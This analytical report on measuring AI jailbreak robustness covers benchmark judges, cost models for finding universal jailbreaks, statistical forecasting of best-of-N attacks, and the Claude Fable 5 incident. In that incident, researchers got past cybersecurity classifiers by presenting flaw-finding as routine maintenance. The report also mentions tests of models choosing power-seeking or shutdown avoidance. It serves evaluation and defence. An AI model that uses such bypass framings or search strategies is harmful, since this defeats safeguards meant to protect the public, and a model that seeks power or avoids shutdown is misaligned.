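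Claude Fable 5 blocked all 360 requests before answering. The benchmark has no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate questions the same filters would block. Gleave reports that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated the question as biology and sent it to a weaker model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed its biology block, so the result may not hold for the later version.

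Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models with both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. It also tests open-weight models without external filters, because an attacker who runs such a model can leave the filters out. But it uses common attack techniques and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so a good score is not evidence that a model can resist an expert attacker.

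### How reliable the judge was

Every count in FAR.AI's benchmark depends on an automated judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-mini. It scored each response on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the response passed all three tests. In a check against human labels, the judge counted few failed attacks as successes but missed nearly a quarter of the successful ones, and the miss rate varied by subject.

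| Subject | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% |

The share of successes the judge missed must vary between biology jailbreaks, because it counted ten on Grok 4.3 as universal. If it had missed a third of successes for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would have scored only 67 percent on average, too low to count as universal. The one-third figure also depends on which responses people checked. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, Timm and colleagues deliberately chose similar numbers of responses that the judge had counted as successes and as failures. An attack that nearly always works produces fewer counted failures, and so probably fewer misses. Even so, finding no biology jailbreaks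 is weaker evidence than finding no cyber jailbreaks.

Nobody has measured how often the judge overlooks successful attacks on the most robust models. The researchers checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful attacks, so they could not estimate this miss rate. This matters for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where a few overlooked successes at the first stage could have eliminated a variant that worked.

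The judge also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and the count does not distinguish universal jailbreaks by severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common rating that would also consider how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Companies currently disagree about how serious universal jailbreaks are. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that one developer treats a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another said fixing a similar one was not on its roadmap.

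### Two ways to price a jailbreak

FAR.AI published two kinds of cost estimate, which give quite different figures for the same model. The simpler one divides the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found:

average cost = total spending / universal jailbreaks found

This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying back gives total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports an average of this kind for cyberattacks on Grok, $24. It is lower than the overall $58 because the overall figure counts a jailbreak only once, even if it works in several subjects.

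The technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in a single subject, and it reports none that was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. This doesn't support the launch announcement's claim that the $58 attack obtained harmful information in every subject.

An average can also mislead because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled an attacker who tries variants one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. This attacker tests each variant on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103. The larger number gives an 80 percent chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time, while keeping the chance of accepting one that works only 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent. The expected cost is

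c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V/W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the share of variants that pass the quick test. V is the number of variants in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try V/W variants on average. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if all successful variants are distinct and rises as they become more alike.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the variants pass the quick test, and one variant in 50 passes both tests. The attacker tries 50 variants and makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each, so the 875 attempts cost $87.50. If R is 1.2, the cost rises to $105. With the same R but no quick test, each variant would need 103 attempts and the total would be $618.

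The table gives the researchers' estimates for both kinds of attacker.

| Subject | Grok 4.5, with quick test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
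| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the cost is $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. The order of the models is more stable. When the researchers varied the settings of their formula, Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the other two models. The figures exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so they don't show what an attacker starting from nothing would pay.

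FAR.AI also says that costs varied more than a hundredfold between models. This figure compares Grok's $58 with the limit of about $14,000 for the two strongest models, which the researchers calculated differently. Using the modeled attacker's costs, the limit is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost in the four subjects where Grok failed, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The gap is large by either method, but it is around a hundredfold only for Grok, the weakest model.

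### What "none found" means

The limit of $14,200 comes from a statistical rule for experiments with no successes. Suppose that a share p of all the variants in a pool would work. The probability that n random variants all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent. If p were any higher, a run of n failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives

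p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If all 1,000 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts fail, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate of about 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. In a pool of 10⁸ variants, that limit would correspond to about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore consistent with any number of universal jailbreaks in the pool from zero to about 300,000. It gives no reason to think that the number is near the upper end. It rules out, with reasonable confidence, a rate as high as Grok 4.5's 6.3 percent, which would mean more than six million. More random tests would lower the limit only slowly. Ten thousand failures would still be consistent with up to 30,000 universal jailbreaks. If the pool contained only one, a tester would have to try 95 percent of the pool to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

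The figure of 300,000 is also approximate because the researchers did not sample evenly from the whole pool. They gave each of the 23 core strategies about the same number of random variants, although some strategies may allow many more combinations than others. The limit also can't be lowered simply by adding the 500 expert variants to the 1,000 random ones, because the expert variants are not a random sample of the pool. None of the 500 succeeded, but the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 0.6 percent among the variants that this red teamer might choose.

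Timm and colleagues turn the rule of three into a price by replacing W, the expected number of variants that pass both tests, with 3. They conclude with 95 percent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. It is safer to read this as a limit on the average cost. If 0.3 percent of variants worked, an attacker would try 333 on average, but the chance of finding one among the first 100 would be

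1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

About one attacker in four would then succeed for less than a third of the average cost. The limit also depends more on the size of the experiment than on the strength of the model. It is the same for Grok's biology filter as for every subject on Claude Fable 5, so it can't show which is harder to break.

More importantly, all these figures apply only to static attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive attacks they left out can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that the strongest approach is to develop most of the attack through persuasion and then use an automated search to make it reliable. He said that a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in weeks, and that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

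An expert may also be cheaper than a random search. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, $14,200 would pay for 71 hours of work, about ten times as long as the UK institute's experts needed for the more robust of its two systems in 2025. Newer models may well take longer, but the $14,200 limit can't be used to estimate how long, because it assumes an attacker who never learns from a refusal.

Fixed tests also become less informative as developers improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal further differences. FAR.AI calls its own test a minimum standard and plans to make it harder. Failing it is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, because the attacks require few resources and other companies already defend against them.

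## A control that failed after release: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had got past its cybersecurity controls, and the US government had responded with an order restricting who could use the model. Anthropic had published its test results on the day of release, so anyone can compare what the testers found with what happened after release.

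### Tests before release

Anthropic rates the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's controls had to keep those abilities from the public. To test the controls, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that older Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so if Fable failed one, that would point to its controls rather than a lack of skill.

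According to ITPro, Anthropic said at the launch that a bounty program had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of that effort went into attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with controls similar to Fable's. In the public part of the program, contestants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks. A smaller group attacked Fable itself in a private contest, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Contestants could not automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, but a real attacker might be able to do both.

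Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5 percent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on Opus 4.7 with their usual controls.

Some outside specialists got further. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic brought in, found a way to use Opus 4.8 with Fable's controls to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the attack on an earlier version of the controls and needed five days to adapt it. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that obtained answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days, its red team extended the attack to longer tasks that used tools. Fable then sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the team could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute was still improving the attack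 when Anthropic released the model.

The statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak was therefore true, but testers had already got past the controls in narrower ways. Anthropic had written in the system card that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfectly robust.

### The bypass and the withdrawal

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon researchers' report at Anthropic's request. According to her account, quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. Because a model has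 to find a flaw before it can repair it, the repairs revealed where the flaws were. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the problem. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

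The government and Anthropic give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

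### The dispute over severity

The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the order gave no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Most of the government's reasoning reached the public through unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials also described the report as coming from a "highly credible trusted partner". Outsiders could not read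 Amazon's report at the time or learn what the other companies had told officials.

Anthropic replied that Fable had done nothing unusual. The company gave the same code to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable's demonstration.

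That is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Anthropic measured the answers that had got past the control, while the officials were worried about the abilities it was meant to block. To settle the matter, someone would have to use the technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Neither Anthropic nor the officials quoted in the press report such a test.

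The order is poor evidence that the jailbreak was severe, because the government already distrusted Anthropic. The two had fought over military uses of Claude, and the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the problem, since it had filed to go public.

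Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had nearly 150 signatures within days. The signatories argued that defenders need these tools to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and that other leading models can do the same work. The second argument partly weakens the first, because defenders lose less without Fable if other models are nearly as good, though it also implies that keeping Fable available helps attackers less. The signatures are also little evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

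Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had made a separate claim, posting screenshots and saying that he had used several AI agents together to get Fable to discuss explosives, chemistry and hacking. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied Fable had produced some of the outputs and said the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also said that he had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, which it regards as its main protection against the worst misuse.

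Part of this disagreement is about definitions. He did get past a safety control if refusal training counts as one, but Anthropic reserves "jailbreak" for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with serious harm. A company that uses the narrower definition will report fewer jailbreaks for the same attacks.

### The safety margin and the repair

After Fable's return, Anthropic published the four categories of request that its cybersecurity classifier is supposed to distinguish. The classifier should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professional testers do legitimately, such as developing exploits. It should allow benign work, including repairs to simple or already identified flaws. The fourth category is low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can also find. Anthropic expects to allow many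 of these requests but blocks a large share as part of its deliberately wide safety margin.

These categories are hard to apply to requests for help with code. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but nobody can tell how hard a flaw is to find until they have found it. The classifier has to decide from the request, the code and what the model has written so far.

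Anthropic places Amazon's bypass within the margin, meaning that the classifier missed something it should have blocked but let through only routine defensive work. That fairly describes the flaws Fable identified. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. The control still failed, although the failure probably did little harm, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

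To repair the control, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, he reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

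The 99 percent figure covers only attempts that use Amazon's technique. An attacker who knows another technique that works half the time would be no worse off after the repair. A high score was also to be expected, because Anthropic had built the classifier to stop this particular behavior. Anthropic does not say how much the test cases differed from the examples in the report, so it is hard to know whether the repair covers a whole attack class or little more than the original prompts.

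Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing center, tested the old and new controls and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon had bypassed the old controls, though that assessment may well be true.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Early launch data reported by Fortune (2026) showed at least 95 percent of sessions running entirely on Fable's own answers, so up to 5 percent already involved a request that the system passed to Opus 4.8. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, Moussouris had written that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the specific technique, which Anthropic did block, but right that the fix would make the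 model worse.

Three months later, Anthropic changed which requests its classifiers block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, states that all users may look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block exploit development and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. They interrupt harmless work less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. In September, any user could openly request most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained through a bypass in June, so whether an answer counts as a successful attack depends on the policy in force at the time.

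### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

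- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The rater may raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but may not lower it.

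One of Anthropic's published examples concerns Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak got a model to find this flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. If the same jailbreak had worked in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been above zero and the rater would have gone on to the other questions. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which would have held the total down. But the rater could then have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly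 shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4.

The rating of Amazon's bypass on this scale depends almost entirely on the first question. If weaker models can do everything the technique obtained, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and the press had described it within a week. If the technique could have unlocked abilities that only Mythos has, the gain is above zero, and the technique's simplicity would raise the rating.

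The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, so the rating can also fall even if nobody fixes anything. If another company releases an equally capable model with weak controls, a serious jailbreak of Fable could drop to CJS-0, although attackers could then do more harm than before. This is reasonable for deciding whether to recall one product, since a recall achieves little when attackers can easily switch to another, but it makes the scale a poor measure of the total danger from AI-assisted hacking.

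### Who should rate a breach

A developer that rates breaches of its own product has an interest in scoring them low. The rule that a rater may only raise the initial level offers limited protection, because the developer has already chosen the four scores that produce that level. The capability gain leaves the most room for judgment, because the developer decides which other models to compare, how hard to test them, and whether to count only the answers in a report or also what the technique might obtain elsewhere.

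Developers are still hard to leave out because they hold the usage records, can test the model with and without its controls, and have to act within hours. In this case, if outsiders had Amazon's code, they could also check the central claim fairly easily by giving the code to the same public models. A developer's rating would be much easier to trust if independent testers regularly received such material and published their own scores.

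CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and rate it. The four criteria are how universally the jailbreak works, whether it survives long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the released content is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The long-task criterion is a useful addition because the UK institute's attack on Fable worked well on single questions but only sometimes on longer work. But government raters would have their own interests too. The National Security Agency had reportedly wanted Fable restricted before its release, so its rating alone would have convinced few of Anthropic's defenders.

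Anthropic already uses the scale in its system card for Fable 5.1, where it says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. That would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks at CJS-3, so readers need to know how many were found at every level and how much testing was done.

Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days of the release, which followed thousands of hours of testing. This is less surprising given how many people gained access, which Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions. If a thousand of them had attacked for one hour each, they would have matched the effort in the whole public bounty. Nobody knows how many people tried or how many succeeded without telling anyone, so we can't use this case to estimate how often tested controls fail. Nobody disputes that the bypass worked. The long argument was over how much it mattered, and counting successful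 attacks could not have settled that.

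## Extrapolating from a few attempts to many

Attackers can make far more attempts on a released model than testers made beforehand, so a developer has to use the results of a few attempts to estimate what many would achieve. This can work fairly well for an attack that testers have already tried.

### Why an average rate is not enough

Suppose that an attack on one harmful request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

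ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attack attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for ten attempts, 63 percent for 100, and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000.

The formula holds for a single request but gives the wrong answer when applied to the average success rate of a set of requests. If one request succeeds on 2 percent of attempts and another never does, their average success rate is 1 percent. After 1,000 attempts on each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at least once on the first request and never on the second, so ASR@1000 is about 50 percent.

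Real sets of requests vary in this way, and statisticians often describe such variation with a Beta distribution. It gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The average of p is a/(a + b). If a is less than 1, the density piles up near zero, which means that many requests are very hard to break. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average is a ratio of two integrals of the same form:

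share unbroken = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the Beta function, the integral of p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. For large N, the ratio approximately follows a power law, a constant times N^(−a), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by about 10^a.

The table shows an invented case with a = 0.5 and b = 50, next to a set in which every request has the same average success rate.

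| Attempts per request | Broken if difficulty varies (a = 0.5, b = 50) | Broken if all requests are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 42% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 78% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 93% | over 99.99% |

The two sets look identical after one attempt and almost identical after ten. They diverge later because the easy requests succeed early and only the hard ones remain. In the varied set, the first attempt on a request succeeds one time in 101, but after 1,000 failed attempts on the same request, the next attempt succeeds only about one time in 2,100.

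### Forecasts from 100 attempts per request

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this calculation predicts real results. They ran three attacks on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request, so they knew the true ASR@1000 for all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Then they drew 100 of those attempts per request, fitted a and b to them, and forecast ASR@1000.

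A simpler method, used for comparison, takes each request's observed success rate as its true p. It fails for any request whose 100 attempts were all unsuccessful, because it sets p to zero and predicts that no further attempt will ever succeed. On average, its forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 12.04 percentage points, compared with 1.66 for the Beta forecasts.

The forecast starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses only the fitted a to extend it:

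ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

In the invented case above, 42 percent of requests had broken after 100 attempts, and this formula predicts 82 percent after 1,000 instead of the correct 78. Because b is as large as 50, the power law is not yet accurate at 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues give a correction for such cases that adds b + (a − 1)/2 to both n and N, which lowers this forecast to 78 percent. Their fitted values of b were all below 17 and mostly below 6, so they seldom needed the correction.

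These are their results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, a classifier built for HarmBench.

| Attack | Fitted a | Simpler method | Beta forecast | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes written by a trained model | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random changes to letters and capitals | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Rewriting by a model trained on known strategies | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

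The fitted values put the first-attempt success rate at roughly 27 percent for the suffix attack and 15 percent for the random changes. But the suffix attack's value of a is much lower, so it gains less from each further attempt, and the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the two attacks by their first attempts would have misjudged which was the greater threat over many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to judging a new medical treatment by its patients' survival after two years and the old one by survival after three. They also found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, left the average one-attempt success rate mostly flat but made success rates vary much more between requests, which the average alone would not show.

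The average error of 1.66 points makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they were, because several of the 12 true values were above 98 percent, where a forecast has little room to miss. The largest error was six points, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the tests included no external filters.

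A small *a* also makes it hard to predict how many attempts an attacker needs. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/*a*) times as many attempts, which is a factor of four if *a* is 0.5 but about 76 if *a* is 0.16, so a slight error in *a* causes a large error in the prediction. Feng and colleagues estimated how many attempts would break 95 percent of requests, and their three published forecasts were within about 20 percent of the actual numbers (466 forecast against 484 actual, 382 against 320, and 197 against 223). But they had used 200 attempts per request, so none of these forecasts reached far beyond the data.

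Choosing a Beta distribution also guarantees that ASR@N approaches 100 percent, because the distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so every request breaks eventually. A filter that reliably blocks a request, though, will never let it through, however many times the attacker tries. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share of requests is unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100 percent. But a few hundred failures look much the same whether a request's success probability is zero or one in a million, so the data provide little evidence of how large that share is.

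### Where the power law comes from

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) found that the success of repeated attacks on several leading models closely followed a power law, which no one had yet explained. This was odd because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law.

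Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle with the same data. Each request did break exponentially fast, but the average followed a power law because a small number of requests had extremely low success rates and made up more and more of the unbroken requests as N grew. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), as it does for a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

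The attack's success rate on one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, climbed faster than any power law would allow, which in this case was a sign of the model's weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

They suggest that so many other models may show a power law because benchmark designers choose tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, or because researchers are more likely to publish a tidy pattern than an untidy one. If the first guess is right, the exponent depends on the list of requests as much as on the model, and a forecast made with one list may not hold for another.

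*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only approximate. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. As a result, the exponent rises slowly with N without levelling off. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, under the stricter of two judges, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000.

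Biroli fitted both theories to the results from 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests, then compared their forecasts with a separate run that used 10,000 versions of each. The model answered each version 300 times in the first run and once in the second. The bell-curve fit therefore used 30,000 answers per request, while Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts. Under the stricter judge, the bell-curve forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 for one Qwen model and 1.07 for the other, and the Beta forecasts by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. A rising exponent would also explain why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

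This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, but it comes from an unusual attack. Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. A smaller experiment with random changes to letters fitted the same theory, but Biroli did not extend it to 10,000 attempts.

The dispute matters little for many decisions. If 5 percent of requests were really unbroken, a forecast too high by a factor of 1.7 would put the figure at 8.5 percent, and a developer would probably respond to either number the same way. The choice of theory matters more for predicting when the last few requests will break.

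Every list of requests is finite, which also complicates forecasts for those last requests. After enough attempts, the hardest request on the list accounts for nearly all of the remaining unbroken share, which then falls exponentially. Halder and colleagues had reported such a switch from a power law to an exponential in early 2026. Biroli attributes it to the size of the list and found that it came later when the list was longer. A similar effect may explain why Llama 3 8B showed no power law.

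A longer list of requests also makes a forecast more precise. In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated the parameter *a* best with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Hundreds of attempts at each of a few dozen requests would give detailed information about those requests but would show little about how difficulty varies across requests.

### Rare behavior at the scale of public use

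If every attempt has failed, the fitting methods have no spread of success rates to fit, and the developer can use only the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids this problem by measuring probabilities instead of counting successes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful sentence is, even if the model has never produced it.

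They also asked a different question. ASR@N depends at large N on the hardest requests, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the single worst query would be among all those that users might send. Let Q(n) be the probability of harmful output that only one query in n reaches. They found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimated C and k from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful sentence, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, it is about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1.7 percent, although no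 query in the test of 1,000 came close to that.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several versions of Claude were to give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this likelihood for the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for an alternative method that fitted a smooth curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

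A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. Such a forecast is still much more informative than a test that found nothing. The measurement itself is a weaker point, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases.

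The method also worked for behavior that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 0.05. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

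The risk of harm can also add up across many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent. A developer who reviews only the worst queries would miss this combined risk.

### How judge errors accumulate

All the forecasts based on counted successes assume that the successes are real. Suppose that a control is perfect, but the judge wrongly reports success on 2.3 percent of attempts, which is how often FAR.AI's judge did so for failed attacks. If these errors are independent, the measured success rate after 100 attempts is

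1 − (1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 90%

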